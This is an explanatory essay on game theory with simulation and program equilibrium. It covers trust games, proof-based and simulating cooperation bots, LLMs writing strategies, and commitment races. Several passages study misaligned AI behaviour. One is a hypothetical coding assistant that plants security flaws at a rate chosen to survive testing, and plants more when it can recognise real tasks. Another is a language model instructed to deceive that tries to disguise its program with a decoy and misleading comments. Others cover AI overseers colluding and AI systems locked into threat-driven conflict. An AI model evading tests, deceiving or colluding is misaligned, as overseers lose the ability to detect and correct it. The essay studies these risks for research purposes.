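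Simulation can hurt both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. If she joins, she puts her share in an account with a random four-letter password. Stealing it would raise his payoff to 200 and leave her with −10, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, he doesn't try, so she can safely accept. But if he can simulate her choice of password for less than 100, he gains by stealing. She expects this and turns down the offer, and both lose the 100 they would have earned.

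They also describe a game in which both sides do best when simulation has a moderate cost. The two could profit from working together, but the deal is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either can refuse to take part, so they cooperate only if the simulator simulates sometimes but not always.

Deciding whether simulation would help in an arbitrary game is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. But when the payoffs have no special structure and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, finding all the equilibria is fast.

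### When only the odds can be predicted

These results assume that the simulator can predict a program's action even when the program randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* examines what happens if simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Its trust game has slightly different payoffs. An honest manager earns each side 20, a cheating one earns the firm 100 and costs the client 100, and simulating costs 2.

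If the client could predict the manager's exact action, it would simulate 80% of the time and the manager would cheat 2% of the time. The client would earn 17.6 and the firm 20. If the client learns only the odds, this cooperation falls apart:

1. Suppose the firm offers a manager that is always honest. It can replace this with one that is honest 99% of the time, because a client who sees those odds still expects 18.8 from trusting it.
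2. The firm can keep lowering the odds. At 85%, the client expects 20 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = 2, which just covers the cost of simulating.
3. The firm can go lower still. Once the client has simulated, it has paid the 2 whatever it does next, so it trusts the manager as long as it expects more than 0. If h is the probability of honesty, this requires 20h to be more than 100(1 − h), so h has to be above 100/120, or about 83.3%. The firm then earns about 33 instead of 20.
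4. At these odds, trusting the manager is worth almost nothing to the client, so the client doesn't recover the cost of simulating and has no reason to do it.
5. Since the client doesn't simulate, the firm has no reason to offer an honest manager, and the client walks out.

The client is in a weak position because it accepts any odds that are barely worth accepting. Suppose it could commit to simulating every time and rejecting any manager that is honest less than 95% of the time. The firm would offer exactly 95% and earn 24, and the client would earn 14 − 2 = 12. The model rules out such a commitment by assuming that the simulator always plays its best response to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it limits their results. A client that deals with many firms might be able to build a reputation for turning down mediocre offers.

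### Partial trust

Cooperation also returns if the client has a safer way to do business with the firm. For example, the client might be able to secretly register its business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. Each side then earns 10 if the manager is honest, and a manager who cheats takes only 25.

A client who has seen the odds now compares full trust with partial trust. Full trust is at least as good when 20h − 100(1 − h) ≥ 10h − 25(1 − h), which simplifies to 85h ≥ 75. The manager therefore has to be honest at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. The firm doesn't want to go below this, because it earns 29.4 from full trust at these odds and at most about 14.3 from partial trust at any odds the client would accept. The client expects about 5.9 from such a manager, which is more than the 2 it costs to simulate.

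The client still won't pay to simulate if it already knows what it will find. So in equilibrium, the firm sometimes offers a manager that always cheats, and the client sometimes skips the simulation and trusts partially.

| | Equilibrium when simulating costs 2 |
|---|---|
| Firm offers a manager that is honest 88.2% of the time | 92% |
| Firm offers a manager that always cheats | 8% |
| Client simulates, then trusts fully or walks out | 31% |
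| Client trusts partially without simulating | 69% |
| Client's average payoff | 3.4 |
| Firm's average payoff | 17.2 |

The 8% is the cost of 2 divided by the 25 that a cheating manager takes from a partially trusting client. Both sides do better than they would by walking out, but the client earns far less than the 17.6 it would get from exact prediction.

A halfway option works only if it cuts the client's possible loss by a larger proportion than its profit. Secure banking does this, halving the profit but cutting the loss by three quarters. Investing half the money would halve both, so it would become worthwhile at the same 83.3% as investing everything.

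For the client to benefit from seeing the manager's policy, the manager also must not know which kind of trust the client has chosen. Otherwise the firm could have the manager cheat whenever the client trusted it partially. Partial trust would then no longer help the client, and the firm could lower the manager's honesty to 83.3% again. More generally, the follow-up proves that predicting the odds can't lead to an outcome that is better for both sides if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a reply that leaves both worse off than necessary.

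Knowing the odds can also help when the two sides need to coordinate. In one example, the firm and the client earn nothing if they pick different projects, and each can get 1 by staying out. If they pick the same project, the client can either trust the firm's program or pull out and get 9 or 10, depending on the project. Without simulation, both stay out. A client who simulates can find out which project the firm has picked and is sure of at least 9, even if the firm offers the lowest level of honesty the client would accept.

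Seeing only the odds of each action is an advantage when the simulated player has something to protect. In the startup example, simulation would reveal that the partner picks her password at random but not which one she picks, so she can safely accept. The follow-up proves that in some games, predicting the odds makes both sides better off while predicting exact actions does not.

### Tests that the agent can't recognise

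A user can test how an agent behaves and use it only if it passes, instead of predicting what it will do in a deal. The agent can't tell the tests from real use, so it chooses one policy for both.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that manages a user's assets and gets 1 from investing them or 3 from stealing them. The user runs the agent once in simulation before using it, and if it steals there, the user doesn't use it and it gets 0. If the agent can't recognise the test and steals with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p and then earns 1 + 2p on average. Its expected payoff, (1 − p)(1 + 2p), is highest when p is 1/4, at 9/8. If the agent could recognise the test, it would invest during the test and steal afterwards, earning 3. With a second test, an agent that couldn't recognise either one would do best never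 to steal, because the extra risk of being caught would outweigh the gain.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it wants to plant security flaws in the code. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws at a fixed rate of 1% of tasks, it would almost never pass every test, and an assistant that did pass would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

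A strategic assistant would plant flaws at the rate that maximizes the expected number it plants. If it gets nothing from writing secure code, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test and plants about 10 flaws if the company uses it. An assistant that passes is still misaligned with a probability of about 27%. Doubling the number of tests would halve the number of flaws, but the chance of passing would stay at about 37%, because the assistant would also halve its rate.

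If the agent valued completing a task honestly even a thousandth as much as planting a flaw, it would have too much to lose and would never plant one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call this the disciplining effect of testing and distinguish it from the screening effect, which is to catch misaligned agents before anyone uses them. They also consider tests that cover several scenarios, such as city and highway driving. An agent might always behave well in one scenario to get a chance to misbehave in another.

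These results fail if the agent can recognise even a small share of real tasks. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 real tasks contain a sign that never appears in a test. The coding assistant's best plan is to write secure code unless it sees the sign, so it passes every test and still plants about 100 flaws. Running more tests would not help. Tests also miss any harm that the company can't detect, and a misaligned assistant would choose such harm whenever it could. The company can publish how many tests it runs and what it does with the results, but it has to hide which tasks are tests.

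### When to make yourself cheap to simulate

An agent should make itself easy to simulate when others avoid dealing with it only because they don't trust it. In the first trust game, the firm earns nothing if simulating it costs more than $20,000. At any lower cost, it earns $25,000, provided that the two sides reach the cooperative equilibrium. Cutting the cost further once it is below $20,000 benefits only the client, which gains $1,250 for every $1,000 cut because the fee is lower and the manager cheats less often.

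The firm still has reason to cut the cost of checking well below the threshold. A client choosing between several firms would prefer the one that is cheapest to check. A lower cost also makes the equilibrium where the client walks out harder to sustain. At a cost of $7,000, the client walks out if it expects the manager to cheat at least 72% of the time, while at $1,000 it has to expect at least 96%.

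Paying the client to simulate would rule out that equilibrium, but *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* argues that this subsidy is unlikely to work in practice. The client would be tempted to check less thoroughly and keep part of the money.

Which of an agent's choices others can predict matters as much as the price of simulating it. A firm that wants clients to trust its manager should make the manager's honesty exactly predictable, for example by committing to programs that make no random choices. The manager then can't reduce its chance of acting honestly to 83.3%. Passwords and other secrets should come from random numbers that a copy of the program can't reproduce.

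An agent in a conflict should make its actions hard to predict. It can still publish its odds if the draw stays secret, as when a rock-paper-scissors player announces that it will play each move with equal probability. With a secret draw, the first player in the number-guessing game would go back to losing 0.8 a round.

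## What changes when both agents can read each other's programs?

In the trust game, only the client could read the other side's program, and it then did whatever suited it best. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, both players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program reads the other's source code and returns an action, so its code also fixes how it responds to what it reads. The two actions determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

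The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect and earn 0. An open commitment doesn't help, because the other player's best reply to any published odds of cooperating is to defect. A leader who sometimes cooperates therefore earns less than 0 on average, and the Stackelberg value is 0.

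### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

1. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2.
2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects. The player who switched then earns 0 at most.
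3. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The program is brittle, because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to cause defection. Two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it separately would each get 0. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand and have reason to expect each other to use it. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 0 against one that ignores its input and defects.

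### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Programs that check for an exact match can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose two players agree on any outcome, and each submits a program that plays its part if the other program is the agreed one and otherwise holds the other player to its maximin payoff. A player who switches programs then earns at most that payoff, so the agreement is stable as long as it gives each player at least that much.

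Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general version of this in 2010. In a two-player game, conditional commitments can support every possible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum it can guarantee itself. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it.

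In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is 0. Suppose the agreed programs make player A defect 60% of the time and player B always cooperate. A earns 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6 on average, and B earns 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2. If B switched to any other program, A's program would always defect, and B would earn at most 0. The unequal deal is therefore an equilibrium, as is the fair one.

In the U/D game, the program equilibria include both the ordinary equilibrium and the outcome of the row player's best commitment. The outcome of a leader's best commitment is a program equilibrium outcome in any two-player game, because a follower who best-responds never earns less than its minimum. Reading each other's code makes good outcomes possible, but the theory gives almost no basis for predicting which outcome will occur.

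### Programs that look for a proof

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four co-authors proposed a more robust design in 2014. Their program searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a version that considers only proofs up to a set length. They called it DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

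As long as the logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. It defects against a program that always defects, since no proof of cooperation exists.

The outcome is harder to work out when DupocBot meets its own copy, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the claim that the two programs cooperate with each other, and let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then C is true." Logicians know how to construct self-referential sentences like S.

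1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof.
2. Together, S and the statement that S has a proof imply C. So C has a proof too.
3. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate. So if S has a proof, C is true.
4. This is exactly what S states, so steps 1 to 3 prove S.
5. Since S now has a proof, step 3 shows that C is true, and the programs cooperate.

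The programs' own logic can carry out this reasoning, so there is a proof for them to find. Critch and his co-authors showed that the argument still works when proof length is limited, if the limit is large enough. The programs don't need identical text, so they can cooperate even if two programmers implement the idea differently.

The program's default matters a great deal. CupodBot reverses DupocBot by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other agent will defect. It defects against its own copy, even though it looks more generous than DupocBot. The proof is the same argument with defection in place of cooperation.

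Programs that search for proofs would take far too long to run, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* determines what they do by proving theorems about them. Some true statements may also have no proof short enough to fit within the search's limit. If the other program cooperates only because its own search failed, DupocBot has to prove that the search failed, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same limit.

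Early attempts to analyse arbitrary code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what the other will do by running it. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

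When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is 20 runs long on average. The last run cooperates and every run before it copies that result, so both programs cooperate with certainty.

To see why nobody gains by switching to another program, suppose a player submits one that cooperates with probability q when it meets Oesterheld's.

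1. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q.
2. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself.
3. The player who switched therefore earns 3 × (0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 0.15 + 1.85q on average.

The payoff is highest, at 2, when q is 1. A program that always defects earns only 0.15. The payoff still peaks at q = 1 for any chance of outright cooperation below two thirds. A smaller chance reduces losses to defectors but makes the chain longer.

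Oesterheld's design responds to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, and it needs no formal logic. However, the other program must not be able to tell that it is running inside a simulation, as in the trust game.

The chain must also not branch. If each program ran the other twice before deciding, every run would start 1.9 new runs on average, and the process would go on forever about 95% of the time. Glass reports that Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the approach to three or more players in 2025. They also found that such programs can't reach every outcome in the folk theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

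### Open and conditional

Like the shop's price-matching promise, these programs are visible and binding, but their actions depend on information about the other side. This distinguishes them from both fixed commitments to an action and private adaptation.

Players can gain from reading each other's programs because each program can base its move on the other's code. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's choice has no effect on what the other does, so each player does better by defecting. In a program game, switching to a program that defects can also change what the other program does. Neither player has to commit first, since both submit their programs at the same time.

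As with any commitment, this works only if the programs are binding. If both players could override their programs after the exchange, they would be playing the ordinary game again.

### Language models that write programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports experiments on both skills that program games require, reading code and writing it.

Researchers tested how well twelve language models could read programs, using 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. They asked the models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was mostly following the code's logic rather than its names.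 Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

An accuracy of 88% means misjudging about 29 of the 239 programs. The question was also fairly easy, because how a program treats a harmless opponent reveals little about how it would treat one that tries to exploit it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

To test program writing, the researchers had two copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other over ten stages. In each stage, each copy wrote a program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program received the opponent's current code as it played, and from the second stage on, the model also saw the opponent's previous program before writing its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated the experiment with a game in which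 players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour.

- Every type scored best against cooperative opponents. The deceptive and purely score-maximising types exploited cooperative ones, but only to a moderate degree.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.
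- The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first stage. After that they relied mainly on the record of past moves.

This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because tit-for-tat needs no access to code and much of the cooperation probably came from repeated play. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up either cooperative or deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

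One deceptive agent tried to hide what its program for the coin game did. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and pick the best reply, using a decoy function and misleading comments to make the program look like a simple rule. But the finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comments, and a reader who traced its main loop would find the prediction step. A better attempt could be harder to detect.

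The researchers also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar code instead of identical code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, with no coordination between the two sides, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Both sides used the same model and instructions, and the instructions encouraged cooperating first, so the test doesn't show how such programs would fare against those written by other models or under other instructions. The test also didn't include an opponent that imitated the code's style to exploit it.

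### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the programs with short texts and has a language model judge what each text implies. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units of money equally with the recipient or takes them all. Each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so an equal split is worth 3.43 to each player, while taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. Each of nine strategies played dictator once against every strategy, including itself. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and made all 81 decisions.

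| Strategy | When it shares | Strategies it shares with | Strategies that share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperative strategies that aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | With strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
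| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | With strategies that respond to the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. For all nine strategies except the top three, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Both unconditional strategies were among these six.

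Mirror's success depends on the judge. When two copies of Mirror meet, the rule "share if they would share with me" is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking. The judge decided that they would share because reciprocity is a cooperative idea, but a less charitable judge could have read the rule correctly and decided the opposite. Programs that use Löb's theorem or Oesterheld's 5% resolve the same ambiguity without a judge.

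Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same pairs and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for the coalition. Errors on such questions can matter, because a strategy that others wrongly classify as selfish loses 3.43 each time, about five times the 0.68 it would lose by sharing with a strategy that didn't deserve it.

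Well-meaning strategies can also clash even when everyone reads them correctly. The coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. When the two meet, each takes from the other and earns 4.11 over the two rounds, instead of the 6.87 each would earn if both shared.

The results depend on each extra unit of money being worth less to a player than the last. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would only move money from one player to the other, with no gain from cooperation. The results also depend on a mixed pool of strategies. If everyone else is selfish, a newcomer playing Mirror earns the same as a selfish one, so universal selfishness is still an equilibrium.

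### From no transparency to full transparency

Agents often know something about each other without having the full code. They may know only that they run on models from the same company, for example. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models this by giving each program a probability for each program it might face. A program cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability above a set threshold, its level of caution. Suppose a program is given a 60% chance of facing DupocBot, a 25% chance of facing a program that always cooperates, and a 15% chance of facing one that always defects. If it would cooperate with the first two, the total is 85%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

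The researchers tried this on eight programs, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above. The eight are DupocBot, CupodBot, the program that always cooperates, the program that always defects, and four that first run the other program against simple test opponents.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate always, 61% of the time, or never. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot at least one time in nine. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, all 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation.

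They next measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. In one version, programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart, and in the other, programs with similar code are hard to tell apart. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
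|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The change is sudden because each program makes a yes-or-no decision. Cooperation is stable once the information is good enough that an agent switching to a defecting program would push the other side's confidence below its threshold. More cautious programs need better information before they will cooperate.

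A theorem in the same work applies when each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. In that case, as long as the players don't randomise over programs, the only possible outcomes are the equilibria of the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Knowing that another agent runs on the same company's model therefore doesn't help if its owner can tell it to defect without anyone noticing. It is harder to say whether anyone can read a real AI system's policy well enough to rule this out.

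More cooperation isn't always good for outsiders. The researchers use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model AI systems that are supposed to check each other but could collude instead. They suggest that people who design oversight in that setting should control how much the systems can learn about one another.

Two of the pairings in the library depend on the open question of whether DupocBot can prove that another search failed. The main results assume that it can't. If it can, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. Full cooperation can appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher ones.

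### The choice of opponents

Eight programs and nine short texts are tiny samples of what players could submit, and adding a few more can change the results. When the researchers added two programs that cooperate with everyone except one named program, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. One of the added programs defects against DupocBot, which earns 0 from it, but cooperates with a program that always defects, which earns 3. Adding two more proof-searching programs brought the share back to 100%.

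Glass points out that no strategy can be safe against every possible addition to the pool, because someone can always write a new strategy that recognises it and treats it differently. A ranking therefore applies only to the pool in which the strategies competed.

The outcome also depends on the starting mix. With strong selection, about 80% of Glass's 2,000 random starting populations ended up with Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry drove out the coalition, and Generous survived. Nearly everyone shares in both outcomes, so average payoffs differ little, but which strategy is safe to submit depends on the outcome. Two agents that meet only once have no evolving population to select an equilibrium, so they need some other reason to expect the same one.

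## What if both agents want to commit first, or both want to wait?

A leader facing one follower never does worse than in equilibrium, as long as the follower is still free to respond. When both sides can commit, each may try to commit first, but in some games each would rather wait.

In Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel in plain view gets 7, because the other driver does best to yield and get 2. But if both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash and each gets 0, the worst payoff in the game. Neither can undo the lock, because a reversible lock would not make the other driver yield.

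Suppose each driver decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to lock the wheel or wait. A driver who waits and sees a locked wheel yields. If both wait, they play the ordinary game and earn 4.67 each in its mixed equilibrium.

1. Let q be the probability that each driver locks. Locking earns 7(1 − q) on average, and waiting earns 2q + 4.67(1 − q).
2. These are equal when q is 7/13, or about 54%, and each driver then earns about 3.23.
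3. The drivers crash 31% of the time, compared with 11% when neither has a lock.

A driver with the only lock would gain 2.33 from it, but when both drivers have locks, each is 1.44 worse off than if neither had one.

Followers can also use commitment to defend themselves. In the U/D game, a column player that commits to L before the row player commits gets 1 instead of 0.5. If it commits to L just as the row player commits to even odds between U and D, both average 0.5.

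### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a race to commit first could become dangerous among advanced AI systems. It considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether a threat was made out of malice. These agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does.

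Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other side by the time it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies the other side carefully may discover a commitment to which its best response is to give in, so it has a reason to bind itself early, before it has learned or thought much. Both agents would do better if both thought longer, but each gains by committing sooner.

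In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems separately rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standard formulas for a fair deal. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later the two systems meet and are locked into a war.

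The two formulas can give quite different splits. Suppose A and B divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of the most each could get. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 117. Each thinks the other is bullying it, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

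One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that they face pressure to commit before they have finished thinking, so they may be less wise then than they later become. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that software can bind itself by changing its own code, that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and that people do threaten each other where there is no authority to stop them.

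An agent can respond more constructively by refusing excessive demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to it early brings no advantage. In the example with 100 units, B would accept A's demand for 67 just under three quarters of the time. A would average about 50 and B about 25, which is worse for B than an even split but much better than certain war.

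This policy deters only agents that adjust their demands to the response they expect. An agent that has already bound itself to demand $9 won't lower its demand when it learns that the other side refuses it almost half the time. It may have reasoned, as the refusing agent did, that compromise would weaken its position. The policy limits the damage in that case but doesn't prevent it. Programs that can make their behaviour depend on each other's code have another option, since neither has to commit first. They still need compatible ideas of an acceptable outcome.

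The question remains open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has committed. In a note dated a few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. Kokotajlo himself is not certain that the problem is a big one. He identifies a real incentive, but we can't estimate from his argument how often AI systems would act on it.

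### A market where both want to lead and one where both want to follow

Some games give both sides a reason to commit first and others don't, as two simple markets show. In the first, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price equals 1 minus their total output. This is a simplified version of von Stackelberg's duopoly. In the second, two firms with no costs sell similar products and choose their prices. Each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, a case of the model in van Damme and Hurkens (2004), *Endogenous price leadership*.

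| Profit per firm | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 1/9 (0.111) | 0.444 |
| Leader | 1/8 (0.125) | 0.446 |
| Follower | 1/16 (0.063) | 0.460 |
| Both commit to the leader's choice | 0 | 0.459 |

When firms choose quantities, the leader produces 1/2 and the follower cuts back to 1/4. If both produce 1/2, the price falls to zero, so this market is a version of Chicken.

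When firms choose prices, the leader charges 0.714, more than the 0.667 that each would charge if they chose at the same time. The follower responds by raising its own price to 0.679, which sends some customers to the leader. The follower gains more because it benefits from the leader's high price and can also undercut it slightly. Each firm would rather the other went first, though both prefer either order to choosing at the same time. If both accidentally commit to 0.714, they earn 0.459 each, so the mistake does no harm.

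*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) gives a general result that covers both markets. It applies to two-player games that look the same from both sides and have only one equilibrium in which both players make the same choice. The payoff of a player that best-responds must also either always rise or always fall as the opponent's choice increases. In these games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once.

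The reasoning is short. Take a game like price competition, where a higher choice by one side helps the other:

1. If the leader's best commitment is below the equilibrium choice, the follower is worse off than in simultaneous play, because a lower choice by the leader hurts it.
2. If the commitment is above the equilibrium choice, the follower's reply is lower than the commitment. Otherwise the game would have another equilibrium with equal choices.
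3. The follower therefore faces a higher choice than the leader does. It also best-responds to what it faces, which the leader need not do. For both reasons it earns more than the leader.

When higher choices hurt the other side, as with quantities, the same argument works in reverse.

The result rules out a middle case in which the leader earns the most but the follower still prefers following to simultaneous play. In *Leadership Games*, a talk on this work, von Stengel concludes that players will find it hard to settle the order of moves themselves, because either both want to move first or both want to move second. This conclusion depends on the game being symmetric. In the trust game, which is not symmetric, the firm wants to commit to honesty and the client is happy to let it.

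### When the players choose the order

Hamilton and Slutsky (1990), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, let two firms choose when to move. In period 1, without knowing what its rival is doing, each firm either commits to a quantity or waits until period 2, when it sees whatever its rival committed to. If both wait, they choose at the same time.

When the firms choose quantities, this game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In two of them, one firm commits to 1/2 and the other waits. In the third, both commit to 1/3 in period 1. The third is implausible because waiting does at least as well as committing to 1/3, whatever the rival does. Hamilton and Slutsky therefore predict that one firm will lead, but they can't say which.

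Compared with waiting, a firm that commits to 1/2 gains 0.014 if its rival waits and loses 0.063 if its rival also commits to 1/2. Committing is worthwhile only if the chance that both commit is below about 18%.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, use this risk to predict which firm will lead when one has lower costs. Suppose the price equals 120 minus total output, and one firm produces at no cost while the other pays 12 per unit. If both commit to their leader outputs, the low-cost firm earns 396 and the other loses 288. The low-cost firm should commit unless it sees more than about a 21% chance that the other firm will also commit. For the high-cost firm, the limit is about 15%. Van Damme and Hurkens assume that players unsure which of two equilibria to expect will settle on the less risky one, a criterion called risk dominance, and prove that the low-cost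 firm then leads.

This prediction is sensitive to details that firms would hardly notice. Adding a third period makes the high-cost firm the leader, and adding a fourth makes the low-cost firm the leader again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this as a sign that a model with several separate periods is unsuitable. They find that the low-cost firm also leads in price competition, although leading is the less attractive role there. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it waits longer.

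The clash in the quantity game happens because firms commit without knowing that their rival is doing the same. In Spencer and Brander's model, each firm learns when the other will move before it chooses a quantity. With no uncertainty about demand, both firms choose to move early, see that neither can lead, and earn 1/9 each. They lose the chance to lead but avoid the clash. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) also finds that firms competing on quantity mostly move simultaneously when they choose the timing, and that one firm leads only under restrictive conditions.

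Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game on students in Berlin. In the main sessions, 30 students played 30 rounds with randomly changing partners. If a leader produced 12 and the follower replied with its best response of 6, the leader would earn 72 and the follower 36. In simultaneous play, each would earn 64.

Students committed early in 61% of their decisions, but fewer than one in ten of these commitments were to the leader's output of 12. Followers often punished leaders who produced a lot. Based on Huck and colleagues' estimate of how followers replied, a leader who produced 12 could expect the follower to produce about 8.8 instead of 6. The leader would earn only about 38, and the follower would give up about 8. Leaders became more cooperative over time, and the share of early commitments to 6 or 7 rose from about 10% in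 the first half of the experiment to 24% in the second.

Unlike the agents in Kokotajlo's argument, these followers did not submit to whatever commitment they found. Their willingness to punish made an aggressive commitment unprofitable, much as a policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands would. But followers in this experiment lost little by punishing a leader, and people might give in more readily if they could lose far more by resisting.

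### Attacks with smart contracts

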